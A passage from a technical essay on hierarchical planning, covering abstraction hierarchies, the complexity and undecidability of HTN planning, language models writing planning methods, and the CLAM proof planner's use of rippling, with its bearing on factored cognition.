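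The Tower of Hanoi satisfies all of them. If the planner ignores every disk except the largest, the solution is one move. Restoring the next largest disk makes it three moves, and restoring the one after that makes it seven. Each restored disk adds a level and roughly doubles the length of the plan. Smaller disks can always sit on larger ones, so the planner can move them out of the way without changing the outline. Meyerson and colleagues gave a language model the million moves of this same puzzle one at a time, but few problems can be decomposed so cleanly. According to *Abstracting the tower of hanoi*, the actual saving also depends largely on how much of the original search space the planner would have explored without abstraction, and few planners explore all of it.

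Montgomery and Durfee also gave the gaps to separate agents, which makes their system much like a tree of workers in factored cognition. Once a level is complete, the agents can fill all its gaps at the same time. In the 81-step example this would take four rounds of 27 units, or 108 units of time instead of 1,080. Their experiments with the Tower of Hanoi confirmed that time grew only with the logarithm of the solution's length. Total computing was higher than with one agent because the agents had to exchange messages. Most agents were also idle most of the time. When Montgomery and Durfee relaxed the assumptions far enough, abstraction became a hindrance.

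### When some outlines fail

Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, also warned that a planner can do worse with abstraction than without it. Their later model estimates how much extra work the planner does when some outlines fail.

Number the levels from n at the top to 0 at the bottom. The top plan has one step and each level multiplies the length by k, so a plan at level i has k^(n−i) steps and the finished plan has k^n. To fill one gap, the planner searches for k actions with b options for each, which costs about b^k. Refining a plan at level i means filling all its gaps, so it costs

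k^(n−i) × b^k.

Now suppose that the planner can refine any given plan with probability p, and that a refinable plan has B possible refinements at the next level. If the planner picks a plan that leads nowhere, it has to exhaust everything below that plan before it can be sure. It first pays for the attempt to refine the plan. With probability p the attempt succeeds and produces B more detailed plans, all of which are also dead ends. The expected cost D(i) of a dead end that starts at level i is therefore

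D(i) = k^(n−i) × b^k + pB × D(i − 1), with D(0) = 0.

The planner's total work is the work of refining the plans that lead to the solution plus the work of trying dead ends. This total behaves differently in three ranges of p.

If p = 1, there are no dead ends, and the result is the same as Knoblock's. If p is below 1/B, the planner tries many dead ends, but each dead end soon runs out because it produces, on average, pB further refinable plans, which is less than one. The planner does more work than with p = 1, but the work grows with the length of the plan in the same way. (At exactly 1/B, it grows faster by a factor of n.) If p is between 1/B and 1, dead ends multiply as the planner works downwards, and the work grows faster by a factor of up to (pB)^(n−1), which is exponential in the number of levels.

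The middle range is the worst in this model because many outlines fail and the planner discovers it late. When the refinement probability p is very low, the planner discovers failures quickly, and when p is very high, it seldom meets one. Bacchus and Yang found that real hierarchies without the downward refinement property usually fall in the middle range. There are many ways to fill in most outlines, so B is large and 1/B is close to zero, and few hierarchies have a refinement probability that low.

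The 81-step example has b = 3, k = 3 and n = 4. With B = 10 and p = 0.5, the amounts of work required are as follows.

| Level | Steps in the plan | Cost of refining it | Cost of a dead end that starts there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 27 | none, if the problem has a solution |
| 3 | 3 | 81 | 19,521 |
| 2 | 9 | 243 | 3,888 |
| 1 | 27 | 729 | 729 |

The third column adds up to the 1,080 units that the planner needs when p = 1. With p = 0.5, it tries about one dead end at each of the three lower levels before it finds a plan that works. This adds about 24,000 units, bringing the total to about 25,000. The total is about 12,000 if p is 0.1 and 8,700 if p is 0.9. If the problem has no solution, the planner in the model needs about 98,000 units at p = 0.5, because it has to rule out every outline.

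These figures overstate the work caused by independent failures. If a plan has ten refinements and each has an even chance of working, all ten fail only about once in a thousand times. A plan that can be refined at all is then almost never a dead end, so the planner discovers nearly every dead end when it first tries to refine it. But the formula for D(i) uses p as the chance that a plan can be refined given that it is a dead end. Using the much smaller chance that independence implies lowers the total at p = 0.5 from 25,000 to about 2,100 and moves the peak from the middle values of p to near 1/B.

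Failures that appear late and waste a lot of work usually share a cause. *Computing Abstraction Hierarchies by Numerical Simulation*, by Bundy, Giunchiglia and colleagues, describes a workshop that has to shape, drill and paint an object from its stock. Only steel objects can be painted, and only one object in stock is steel. If the hierarchy leaves painting until last, the planner may choose an object that isn't steel and then work through the ways of shaping and drilling it, all of which fail because the object can't be painted. The model's middle range describes cases like this, where one early choice spoils every refinement, better than it describes cases with many small, unrelated risks.

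### Gaps that affect each other

So far we have assumed that the planner can fill each gap independently. In the Toronto example, this assumption fails if paying for a taxi at one end of the journey leaves the traveller without enough money for a taxi at the other. The planner may then fill the first gap, fail to fill the second, go back to try another way of filling the first, and so on. If j gaps affect each other, the planner may have to search up to b^(jk) possibilities instead of j × b^k.

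In the 81-step example, the nine-step plan has nine gaps. Filling them separately takes 243 units. If all nine interact, filling them together can take 3^27 units (about 7.6 × 10^12). Even by the higher estimate, backtracking between levels added only about 24,000 units, fewer than the 3^12 (531,441) that four interacting gaps can require. The comparison with 3^27 doesn't depend much on the choice of B. With 1,000 refinements per plan instead of ten, the model's total at p = 0.5 rises to about 180 million, which is still tiny by comparison.

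Interaction between gaps therefore slows planning far more here than failed outlines do. Bacchus and Yang similarly conclude that, in general, the most important feature of abstraction is its ability to break a problem into smaller, independent subproblems. If it does this, abstraction speeds up a planner with a fixed number of levels on long enough plans, even if the planner has to search through every outline. When gaps do interact, the worst case need not occur, since the planner may happen to fill the first gap in a way that suits the others. But in hierarchical task networks, where the steps of different subtasks may interleave, interaction can make planning undecidable.

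### Choosing what to leave out

Two programs from the 1990s tried to choose the levels automatically. *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (Knoblock, 1994) describes one of them, Alpine, which compares the preconditions and effects of the available actions. It then sorts conditions into levels so that filling in the details can never change a condition that the outline has established. In Knoblock's tests, it needed at most 4.5 seconds per problem, and its hierarchies were significantly better than those of ABSTRIPS. But Knoblock acknowledges that Alpine does not guarantee that the planner can fill in the details at all. The rule against changing established conditions can also be so strict that only a single-level hierarchy satisfies it.

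Bacchus and Yang's program, Highpoint, starts from Alpine's result and estimates how often outlines can be filled in. It picks random pairs of actions that could follow each other in an outline, gives a planner a limited time to fill the gap between them, and counts the successes. If a short sequence of actions can fill the gap between every such pair without disturbing anything at a higher level, the hierarchy must have the downward refinement property. Checking pairs of actions is then enough to guarantee that the planner can fill in whole plans.

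When the check fails for some pairs, Highpoint changes the hierarchy. It moves the conditions most likely to cause trouble to a higher level, so that the planner deals with them before doing much work. It also merges two levels if the estimated chance of success between them is below a threshold.

Bacchus and Yang compared the two programs on three kinds of problem. In the first, a robot moved boxes between rooms and could not open some of the doors. With Alpine's hierarchy, the planner considered the doors last, so it worked out how to attach or load boxes for routes that were impossible. It considered the doors earlier with Highpoint's hierarchy and was almost twice as fast. In the second, most computers and printers were out of reach of a power outlet, and Highpoint was more than three times as fast after merging two levels. In the third, cargo had to be sent through airports, few of which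 were working. Highpoint was about four times as fast there after merging all the levels that mattered, so the planner did best with effectively no hierarchy.

Highpoint took longer than Alpine to produce its hierarchies, but it made up the extra time after a number of problems, or after a single large one. When every door could be opened, both programs produced the same hierarchy, so Highpoint's extra time brought no benefit.

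Bundy and colleagues tested both programs again and found a smaller advantage for Highpoint on the robot problem. With two doors locked, the average time for eight-step plans was 39 seconds with Alpine's hierarchy and 29 with Highpoint's. Alpine's poor average came entirely from a few problems on which the planner backtracked extensively, which again suggests that dead ends are rare but time-consuming. Their own program, Resistor, chooses the levels without doing any planning. It treats a condition as harder to achieve if the actions that produce it have many preconditions, and as easier if many different actions produce it. Resistor took less than a second per domain, compared with 8 to 22 seconds for Highpoint, and its hierarchies did slightly better on the robot problem and on larger versions of the computer problem.

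A single value of p cannot capture much of this variation. Bacchus and Yang therefore also considered probabilities that differ between levels, and found that hierarchies usually do better if the chance of success rises towards the bottom, where a failure wastes the most work. This is hard to achieve, because plans get longer at each level and every gap must be filled. If each gap can be filled 90% of the time, independently of the others, the planner can refine a three-step plan 73% of the time but a 27-step plan only 6% of the time. For the longer plan to do as well, each of its gaps would have to be fillable almost 99% of the time.

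## Hierarchical task networks: the cost of interaction between subtasks

An abstraction planner gets its outline by leaving out preconditions, whereas in hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, people write a library of recipes for breaking large tasks into smaller ones. This resembles factored cognition with written instructions for every worker. Theorists have worked out how hard it is to make the subtasks fit together. The difficulty depends mostly on whether steps from different subtasks may interleave.

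### Tasks, methods and constraints

Researchers had built HTN planners since the mid-1970s, but there was little theory about them until *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) defined them precisely. One of its examples is a trip from Washington, D.C., to Las Vegas, made up of four tasks: go to Las Vegas, get rich, see a show and go home. A task network is a collection of tasks like these, together with constraints that can fix the order of two tasks or require a fact to hold before, after or between them. For example, the traveller might insist on getting rich before seeing the show.

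A primitive task is an action that someone can carry out directly. A compound task must first be replaced by smaller tasks. A decomposition method pairs a compound task with a task network that may replace it. For example, one method for going from X to Y is to rent a car and then drive. The planner picks a compound task, replaces it using one of its methods, and repeats until only primitive tasks remain. Constraints on a task also apply to the tasks that replace it, so if the journey has to come before the show, renting the car does too. Finally, the planner looks for an order in which every action is possible and all the constraints hold.

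In ordinary planning, any sequence of actions that reaches the goal is a valid plan. In HTN planning, the planner must also derive the sequence from the original task network using the methods. One reason is that some tasks are not goals. A round trip ends where it began, so a planner that only had to reach the final state could return an empty plan. Another reason is that users may want to rule out some ways of reaching a goal. Someone without a driving licence could get to New York by learning to drive, passing the test and then driving there. A user who objects to this plan can write the method for driving so that it applies only to people who already have a licence. The hierarchy therefore controls how the work is done as well as its result, much as Ought wanted to supervise the process of reasoning as well as its outcome.

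### Two tasks that have to agree

Erol and colleagues proved that no program can decide, for every HTN problem, whether a plan exists. Their proof uses context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for rewriting symbols until only letters are left. Here are two small grammars.

| | Rules | Strings it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar 1, starting from S | S → aX; X → b; X → Sb | ab, aabb, aaabbb, … (some a's, then equally many b's) |
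| Grammar 2, starting from T | T → aT; T → aY; Y → bb | abb, aabb, aaabb, … (some a's, then exactly two b's) |

The only string that both grammars can produce is aabb. That is easy to see here, but computer scientists have long known that no program can tell, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether they share a string. The proof takes three steps to turn this question into a planning problem.

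1. Every symbol becomes a compound task and every rule becomes a method. The rule X → Sb, for instance, becomes a method that replaces task X with task S followed by an action for the letter b.
2. Every letter becomes two actions, which I call "put" for grammar 1 and "take" for grammar 2. Putting an a is possible only when a fact called "turn" is true. It makes "turn" false and leaves an a waiting. Taking an a is possible only when "turn" is false and an a is waiting. It removes the a and makes "turn" true again.
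3. The initial task network contains S and T, with no order between them. "Turn" is true at the start and has to be true at the end.

The "turn" fact makes the two tasks alternate, and each "take" has to match the "put" just before it. A plan therefore exists exactly when S and T can expand into the same string. To produce aabb, the planner expands S through aX, aSb and aaXb, and T through aT and aaY. The plan is put a, take a, put a, take a, put b, take b, put b, take b.

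If the planner had replaced X with b straight away, S would spell only ab, but T cannot spell anything shorter than abb. After four actions, T would still have to take a b, and none would be available. Replacing X with b would work if S were the only task, and it fails only because T requires a longer string. Either task can easily spell some string, so the only difficulty is making their choices agree.

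A program that tries every combination of methods will eventually find a plan if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. Suppose S could produce only even numbers of a's and T only odd numbers. The two tasks could alternate indefinitely without ever finishing together. A person can see why, and a program could check for this particular pattern, but no program can recognise every case in which the tasks will never finish together.

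The question is undecidable even though there are only finitely many facts and so finitely many states of the world. In ordinary planning, having finitely many states makes it decidable, because a plan never has to pass through the same state twice. In the grammar problem, the world returns to its initial state after every "take", but the list of unfinished tasks can keep growing. The result holds even if every method has at most two subtasks in a fixed order, which leaves only the interleaving of the two top-level tasks free.

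### How much each restriction helps

Erol and colleagues also worked out how hard planning is under various restrictions, and *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning* (Alford, Bercher and Aha, 2015) made several of the results more exact. The table gives the resources needed for the hardest problems of each kind, as a function of problem size. Variables are placeholders, such as X and Y in "go from X to Y".

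| Restriction | Without variables | With variables |
|---|---|---|
| None | undecidable | undecidable |
| Total order: every network fixes the order of its tasks | exponential time | doubly exponential time |
| Regular: at most one compound task per network, after all the primitive ones | polynomial memory | exponential memory |
| Acyclic: no task can reappear in its own decomposition | exponential time, given lucky guesses | doubly exponential time, given lucky guesses |
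| Acyclic and totally ordered | polynomial memory | exponential memory |
| Primitive tasks only | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Primitive tasks only, totally ordered | polynomial time | NP-complete |

If a problem is NP-complete, a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a fast general way to find one. Problems that need only polynomial memory may still take exponential time.

Erol and colleagues conclude that handling interactions among non-primitive tasks is the most difficult part of HTN planning. Total order limits those interactions because each task finishes before the next one starts, so only the states in which a task begins and ends matter to the rest of the plan. A program can therefore build a table showing which states each task can turn into which others. With ten facts there are 1,024 states, so the table has about a million entries per task, plus more if some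 facts have to stay true throughout. The table is large but finite, and once it is complete, planning no longer requires knowing how each task works inside. If tasks are interleaved, such a table is not enough, because another task may change the state halfway through.

Acyclic methods instead help by limiting how deeply each task can be expanded, so there are finitely many ways to expand it. Erol and colleagues give the example of manufacturing, where a product is assembled from components made from simpler parts. In the grammar problem, this restriction would forbid the rule X → Sb, because it brings back S.

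Thomas Geier and Pascal Bercher showed in 2011 that planning also becomes decidable if the planner may insert actions that don't come from any method. When a task reappears inside its own decomposition, the planner can cut out the loop and insert any actions that were lost, so it need only consider acyclic decompositions. In the grammar problem, S could spell ab and T could spell abb, and the planner would insert an extra "put b".

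That plan no longer shows that the grammars have a string in common, and task insertion would also let a planner add driving lessons to the trip to New York. Task insertion makes planning easier by giving up some of the control the hierarchy was meant to provide. It is useful when the methods are incomplete. At a 2025 workshop of the planning conference ICAPS, Chan, Roberts and Nau presented a planner for uncertain environments that uses methods where it has them and ordinary search elsewhere. In preliminary tests on one hand-made domain, it performed better when it had more methods.

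### Relaxations that are harmless only separately

The regular restriction constrains both the initial network and the methods. *Symmetries and Other Variations of “End-Recursive” HTN Problems* (Tang and Bercher, 2026) studies the effects of relaxing each constraint.

The first variant allows any initial network, including one with several compound tasks side by side. Planning still needs only polynomial memory because every method puts its compound task last. The planner must finish the method's actions before it can expand that task, so unfinished work doesn't accumulate. With two initial tasks and methods of at most five subtasks, the planner never has more than 12 tasks on its list.

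Next, they kept the restriction on the initial network but let the compound task come first in some methods and last in others. This is also harmless, because the planner can work forwards from the start and backwards from the goal, so actions that follow the compound task do not accumulate either.

With both changes, planning is undecidable, even if the initial network contains just two compound tasks. The closing actions of one task may have to alternate with the opening actions of the other, so working from both ends no longer keeps the list short. Grammar 1 has methods of this kind, since S → aX puts the compound task last and X → Sb puts it first.

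Tang and Bercher found a similar boundary for tail-recursive problems, in which a task may reappear only as the last step of its own decomposition. These problems are decidable, but allowing a single action after the recurring task makes them undecidable. This is a reason to be wary of testing changes one at a time when designing rules for splitting work.

The paper also corrects a confusion about the word "regular". Erol and colleagues allowed the compound task to appear anywhere in a network in their text, as long as its position was fixed, but required it to come last in a note to their table. Later papers adopted the narrower definition and cited the proof for the wider one. The complexity is the same for both, so no known result changes, but the discrepancy seems to have gone unnoticed for about 30 years.

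### Checking a finished plan

*A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) separates deciding whether a plan exists from plan verification, which means checking whether a given sequence of actions could have come from the hierarchy. Verification matters for oversight because a supervisor may receive finished work and want to know whether it followed the permitted methods.

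In ordinary planning, a plan is easy to check by going through the actions in order and confirming that each is possible and that the final state meets the goal. *More than a Name?*, by Bercher, Höller and colleagues, explains that verification in HTN planning is NP-complete, even if the actions have no preconditions or effects. The hard part is working out which decompositions could have produced the actions. An auditor would have a similar problem with a long list of expenses from several overlapping projects if each expense were allowed only as part of a complete, approved package. Each expense might look fine on its own, but the auditor would have to find a way to assign all of them to complete packages at once.

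Most of the difficulty disappears if the planner also provides the decompositions it used, because the supervisor can repeat them and compare the result with the plan. A record of how someone split a task is therefore useful even when the supervisor can see every action. But it shows only that the planner followed the methods, not that the methods were good.

### Describing what a compound task does

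In standard HTN planning, a compound task is just a name whose meaning comes entirely from its methods, so a planner cannot determine what the task will achieve without expanding it. Many researchers have therefore given compound tasks their own preconditions and effects. For example, moving an object might have the precondition that the object is in one place and the effect that it is in another. One method for this task is to pick the object up and put it down.

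Such descriptions are useful only if the methods satisfy them. Bercher and colleagues compare several rules for this, which they call legality criteria. The weakest requires only that some subtask needs each stated precondition and some subtask produces each stated effect. A later subtask may undo the effect, so the description can be misleading. A stricter rule, adapted from Biundo and Schattenberg, requires every permitted order of the subtasks to end with all the stated effects true, provided the subtasks can run. Even this rule is not a full guarantee, because compound subtasks can have side effects that their descriptions leave out.

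None of the four criteria that Bercher and colleagues analysed makes planning decidable. All four allow blank descriptions, so one can make any HTN problem satisfy them by leaving its descriptions blank. Bercher and colleagues note that requiring people to write descriptions might lead to a different result. In practice, descriptions can still expose mistakes in methods, rule out hopeless plans before the planner expands them, and make plans easier to explain.

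Marthi, Russell and Wolfe proposed a more informative kind of description, called angelic semantics. It describes a task by all the states that its full decompositions can reach, and the planner chooses among them. In the weekend trip example, booking transport can leave the friends with 550 or 440 euros, depending on the flight. A room costs 500 euros, so a planner can infer from this description that the outline can work if the friends have 550 euros left. It could not infer this from the description "transport is booked". But someone has to work out the reachable states, and the approach assumes totally ordered methods.

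In *A Formal Analysis of Hierarchical Planning with Multi-Level Abstraction*, Staud distinguishes effects that a task must achieve from effects that a planner only predicts. In his example, a city consists of quarters, which consist of buildings. A residential quarter must provide housing, and the planner may also predict that it will raise property values. The city planner treats each quarter as a single action, and a separate planning process then works out its buildings.

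Staud analyses three kinds of problem. In the easiest, a quarter can always be built once its preconditions hold. In the next, a quarter may be impossible to build, for instance because of blocked land, but rearranging the other quarters would not help. In the hardest, rearranging them might help, because a quarter may need electricity from a power plant in another one. With n quarters, k alternatives for each, and B states to search within each one, his formulas give the following amounts of search for n = 5, k = 3 and B = 1,000.

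| Kind of problem | Formula | States searched |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters always succeed | n × B | 5,000 |
| Quarters may fail independently | n × k × B | 15,000 |
| Quarters may depend on each other | n × k^n × B | 1,215,000 |
| Ordinary HTN planning | B^n | 10^15 |

The figure for dependent quarters is probably too low for the worst case. It assumes that a quarter affects the others only through its kind, but whether one quarter is feasible might depend on exactly how the planner arranged the buildings in another. The planner might then have to search combinations of internal plans, as in the last row. Staud handles the power plant by making electricity an explicit fact at the level of quarters. The city planner can then deal with the dependency before anyone plans a building, which can make the quarters independent of each other.

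This works even when the predictions are imperfect. In the example, if a program predicts whether a quarter can be built with 90% accuracy and independent errors, the expected search is at most 6,000 states, compared with 5,000 for a perfect predictor. As with voting in the Tower of Hanoi, errors with a shared cause could make the result much worse.

### Hand-written methods in practice

These worst cases may be a poor guide to ordinary problems. People have used HTN planners for web services, robotics, computer games and military planning despite undecidability. SHOP, an influential planner from 1999, decomposes tasks in the order in which their actions will happen, so the current state is always available to it. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) finds that planners of this kind have much simpler search mechanisms than planners that reason about partly ordered plans.

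Good methods can also replace a lot of search. The planner HyperTensioN won the first HTN track of the International Planning Competition in 2020 using efficient recursion and bookkeeping, without a heuristic to estimate the remaining work. According to *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues, 2026), few planners with heuristics took part that year, and in 2023 planners based on PANDA's heuristics won every total-order track.

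The objection is right about practice, but the successes fit the theory. The main competition track requires totally ordered tasks, which rules out the interleaving that makes planning undecidable. Domain experts have also written the methods in advance, so the planner only has to choose among sensible splits. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) calls the need for a complete and correct set of methods a major stumbling block. For factored cognition, these successes are good evidence that splitting works when experts can describe the procedure beforehand, but much weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

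### Language models as authors of methods

If language models could write the methods, this obstacle would be much smaller. In *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 2,270 planning problems in ordinary language and asked it for formal models that a planner could use. Of the models without a hierarchy, 20% had valid syntax and 17.7% led to a plan, compared with 1.3% and 0.75% of those with a hierarchy.

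This is weak evidence about current language models, because Gemini 2.0 Flash is old, the system did not let it correct its mistakes, and the problem descriptions contained no information about hierarchy. A more lasting difficulty is that a formal model can be valid and still describe the wrong task. In one example, a method for moving a block to the table left out the step of lifting it off the block below. The planner still found a plan and reported no error, and the researchers had no automatic way to check whether a formal model matched the original description.

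*ChatHTN* (2025) describes another approach, a planner that keeps the hand-written methods and asks a language model only when a method is missing. Xu and Muñoz-Avila extended it so that it also learns from the answers. Each compound task has stated effects, and the planner adds a check after the language model's suggested steps that those effects hold. If they don't, it rejects the suggestion.

Suppose the task is to rescue Maria from a disaster area, and the model outputs a plan in which a drone picks her up, flies to the safe haven and sets her down. The planner confirms that Maria ends up at the haven. It then works backwards through the steps to find the conditions they need, such as Maria and the drone being in the same place, and replaces the names with variables. The resulting method also works for John, without another query. In tests on two domains, with one hand-written method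 removed at a time, learning reduced the number of queries to GPT-4 Turbo, and the planner solved at least as many problems as it did without learning.

The check makes accepted plans correct relative to the stated effects, whichever model suggests the steps. It cannot detect a side effect that the description leaves out. The stated effect of a rescue is only that the survivor is at the haven, so a method that left the drone unable to fly again would pass. A later rescue might then fail, and the planner would have to backtrack. People still wrote most of the hierarchy in these tests, so the tests show that a model can fill gaps in a good set of methods, not that it can design one. *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* (2026) goes further by learning reusable methods from tiny problems and testing them on larger ones. One of its four domains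 has no meaningful names, so the language model can't rely on recognising a familiar problem.

Language models can also help by writing heuristics instead of methods. Meneguzzi and colleagues had nine models do this for seven domains with existing hierarchies. A configuration fixed in advance solved more of the 180 problems than either of two standard heuristics in the same planner. Choosing the best model's result for each problem, which is possible only in hindsight, roughly matched PANDA. A bad heuristic can waste time, but it cannot make the planner accept an invalid plan, because the methods and the rules for actions still determine what counts as a solution.

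## The CLAM proof planner: planning a proof before carrying it out

CLAM, a program from the University of Edinburgh, also used a library of recipes that people had written in advance, but its recipes described steps in mathematical proofs. Its designers wanted it to plan a whole proof in a few large steps and then pass the plan to a prover, which would fill in the details with little search. CLAM found many proofs, including one that a small computer's design was correct, but planning ahead explained less of this success than the designers had expected.

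### Describing what a proof step does

Alan Bundy proposed the idea in *The Use of Explicit Plans to Guide Inductive Proofs* (1988). He started from a prover by Robert Boyer and J Moore that was very good at proofs by induction. It relied on rules of thumb, and the published descriptions did not always explain why the rules worked. The prover also applied them in a fixed order, and Bundy wrote in *The Use of Proof Plans in Formal Methods* (1990) that this made it brittle.

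He proposed describing each common proof step by a proof method. Like an action in ordinary planning, a method has preconditions and effects, which here describe the goal before and after the step. Each method has a tactic that carries out the step. A planner can chain methods so that the effects of one meet the preconditions of the next. It then combines their tactics into one program for the theorem, and a prover runs it. CLAM's main prover was Oyster, which, like LCF, built each proof from basic rules of inference, so a badly written method could not lead to a false theorem.

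Bundy specified exactly what a method must do. If a goal meets the method's preconditions and the tactic succeeds, the result must have the stated effects. For a simple version of the plan for induction, he proved that the whole plan meets its specification if each of its methods does. The parts of such a plan are certain to fit together if the prover can complete each of them.

A tactic can fail even when the goal meets its method's preconditions. For example, a goal might contain the expression even(s(x)), where s(x) is the number after x. The definition of "even" covers 0, s(0) and s(s(x)), which is even exactly when x is. One of Bundy's methods moves an s from inside a function to the outside. The goal meets that method's preconditions, but the tactic fails because no rule covers even(s(x)). Stricter preconditions could rule this out, but as Bundy noted, checking them would in practice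 mean running the tactic "unofficially" first to see whether it worked.

### Induction and rippling

Induction is the standard way to prove a statement about every natural number. The base case is to prove the statement for 0. The step case is to prove that if the statement holds for some number x, it also holds for the next number, s(x). The assumption about x is the induction hypothesis. Together the two cases cover every natural number. Computer programs often repeat an operation any number of times, and many circuit designs work for numbers of any length, so proofs that they are correct usually need induction.

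Induction always gives a sound split, but not always a useful one. If a theorem has several variables, the prover must choose which one to do induction on. It must also choose among infinitely many forms of induction, such as going up in steps of two. Many of these choices lead to a step case the prover cannot complete.

The goal in the step case usually looks like the hypothesis with extra parts added. Rippling marks these parts, called wave fronts, and applies only rules that move them out of the way and leave everything else intact. Once a copy of the hypothesis appears inside the goal, the prover can use the hypothesis, a step Boyer and Moore called fertilisation.

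The standard example is the associativity of addition, x + (y + z) = (x + y) + z. The proof uses only the definition of addition, which consists of two rules:

- 0 + y = y
- s(x) + y = s(x + y)

Here is the whole proof. The last column counts the plus signs that the marked s's still have to cross.

| Line | Formula | Method | Plus signs left to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x + (y + z) = (x + y) + z | (the theorem) | |
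| 2 | 0 + (y + z) = (0 + y) + z | induction on x, base case | |
| 3 | y + z = (0 + y) + z | symbolic evaluation, first rule | |
| 4 | y + z = y + z | symbolic evaluation, first rule; both sides are now the same | |
| 5 | s(x) + (y + z) = (s(x) + y) + z | induction on x, step case; line 1 is now the hypothesis | 3 |
| 6 | s(x + (y + z)) = (s(x) + y) + z | rippling, second rule | 2 |
| 7 | s(x + (y + z)) = s(x + y) + z | rippling, second rule | 1 |
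| 8 | s(x + (y + z)) = s((x + y) + z) | rippling, second rule | 0 |
| 9 | s((x + y) + z) = s((x + y) + z) | fertilisation, using line 1 to replace x + (y + z); both sides are now the same | |

*Proof Planning Methods as Schemas* (Richardson and Bundy, 1999) reproduces CLAM's plan for this theorem. The plan, only a few lines long, is to use induction on x, finish the base case by symbolic evaluation and a check for trivial truths, and finish the step case by rippling and fertilisation.

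Deleting the s's from any of lines 5 to 8 gives line 1 again, so the hypothesis is never lost. Every rippling step must also reduce a numerical measure of the differences, such as the simple count in the last column. Toby Walsh, who worked out the theory with David Basin, recalls in *Adventures in Mathematical Reasoning* (2020) that they proved in general that rippling preserves the hypothesis and always ends. An ordinary rewriting program could apply associativity in one direction and then the other forever, but a planner that uses rippling can safely apply such a rule in both directions.

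CLAM also used rippling to choose the induction. It first checked whether the available rules could move the wave fronts that each choice would create. Induction on y would give x + (s(y) + z) = (x + s(y)) + z. The second rule moves the s on the left outwards once, to x + s(y + z), but then both sides are stuck because neither rule covers an s to the right of a plus sign. Induction on z is stuck from the start. Only induction on x lets every s move all the way out. This check takes little computation and rejects splits that are sound but don't lead to a proof.

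### What CLAM proved

In experiments the Edinburgh group published in 1991, CLAM planned a proof that multiplication is associative using 17 method steps. The corresponding Oyster proof had 665 inference steps. With only two options at each step, there would be about 131,000 possible sequences of 17 steps and about 10^200 of 665 steps. Real search does not try every sequence, but the comparison gives an idea of how much larger steps can reduce a planner's search. The reduction depends on people having already worked out which sequences of small steps belong together.

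Plans were also shorter because they left out routine matters, such as checking that each expression is of the right type. Cantu-Ortiz (1997), in *Proof Planning for Automating Hardware Verification*, found that such checks took about 70% of Oyster's time on average.

By 1996, CLAM used only about a dozen tactics. Bundy's *Proof Planning* reported that CLAM found plans for a high percentage of the theorems tested, rarely had to backtrack, and had no trouble with interaction between goals, the main source of difficulty in abstraction planning and HTN planning. A likely reason is that a proved statement stays proved. Proving the step case cannot make the base case false, whereas achieving one subgoal with blocks can undo another. The closest thing to interaction was when a proof broke down and needed a change to an earlier step, such as a different form of induction. CLAM then restarted from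 that step.

The largest test was Cantu-Ortiz's work on hardware. He described what a circuit should do and how its parts were connected, and CLAM had to plan a proof that the two descriptions agreed. Most of the circuits handled numbers of any length, so testing could not cover every case. His most ambitious example was the Gordon computer, a simple microprocessor that other researchers had verified by hand. The table shows some of his results.

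| Circuit | Planning time | Time to run the plan | Human work | Lemmas supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adder, first version | 53 seconds | 4 minutes | 116 hours | 2 |
| Adder, with numbers represented differently | 47 seconds | 2 minutes | 20 hours | 2 |
| Arithmetic logic unit, first version | 4 minutes | 234 minutes | 80 hours | 2 |
| Arithmetic logic unit, with numbers represented differently | 11 minutes | 274 minutes | 8 hours | 2 |
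| Multiplier | 36 seconds | 2 minutes | 48 hours | 6 |
| Gordon computer | about 30 minutes | 274 minutes | 560 hours | 4 |
| Gordon computer with one instruction changed | 24 minutes | 232 minutes | 1 hour | 4 |

The human hours are rough, since Cantu-Ortiz counted the weeks he spent and multiplied by 40. He spent about 120 hours understanding and describing the Gordon computer and another 440 improving the methods and CLAM itself. He expected similar processors to need far less work. The one hour he spent on the modified computer is weak evidence of this because he only replaced the computer's addition instruction with one that does nothing. The first arithmetic logic unit is better evidence because it is a different circuit from the adder, and the methods he had extended for the adder worked on it without further changes, although CLAM's code needed debugging.

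The results also show how much time a good split can save when the parts have already been proved. A processing unit consists of an arithmetic logic unit whose output goes to a shifter, which moves the digits of a number left or right. Cantu-Ortiz gave CLAM the theorems about these two components as lemmas. CLAM then planned the proof for the combined unit in a fraction of a second, and Oyster carried it out in one second, although the proof for the arithmetic logic unit alone had taken hours.

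CLAM eventually found a plan for every circuit that Cantu-Ortiz tried, but this is less impressive because he could adjust the methods, their order and the lemmas until the planner succeeded.

### Planning ahead without knowing the formula

*A Critique of Proof Planning* (Bundy, 2002) compared the original hopes for proof planning with what had happened. The first hope was that the planner would complete its plan before any of it was carried out. This proved impossible because the planner usually could not check a method's preconditions against an abstract description of the goal. For rippling, it has to know whether the goal contains a wave front and whether some rule matches the expression around it. In the associativity proof, it can't tell whether the rule for line 8 applies until it has the formula in line 7, and the simplest way to get that formula is to carry out the earlier steps.

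Bundy therefore described what CLAM did in practice as a mixture of planning and execution, which worked through the proof in order from one end. CLAM still left most of the detailed inferences for Oyster to do afterwards, but it had to work out the actual formula at each step. Researchers also tried proof planning in games such as Go, where the difficulty was even greater because a player's next move depends on how the opponent replies.

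Christian Horn's system Oyster2 tested how much the separate plan helped. It checked a method's preconditions and, if they held, ran the tactic immediately and examined the result. It performed about as well as early versions of CLAM. Bundy concluded that if a planner applies each tactic as soon as it can, planning has no advantage over Horn's approach. Most of the benefit evidently came from the preconditions, which both systems used to choose which step to try next.

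This fits CLAM's low rate of backtracking. Planning first saves work when it exposes a dead end before the prover has done the detailed work. For the second arithmetic logic unit, that detailed work took 25 times as long as the planning. If good preconditions already keep the planner out of most dead ends, finishing the plan first saves little work.

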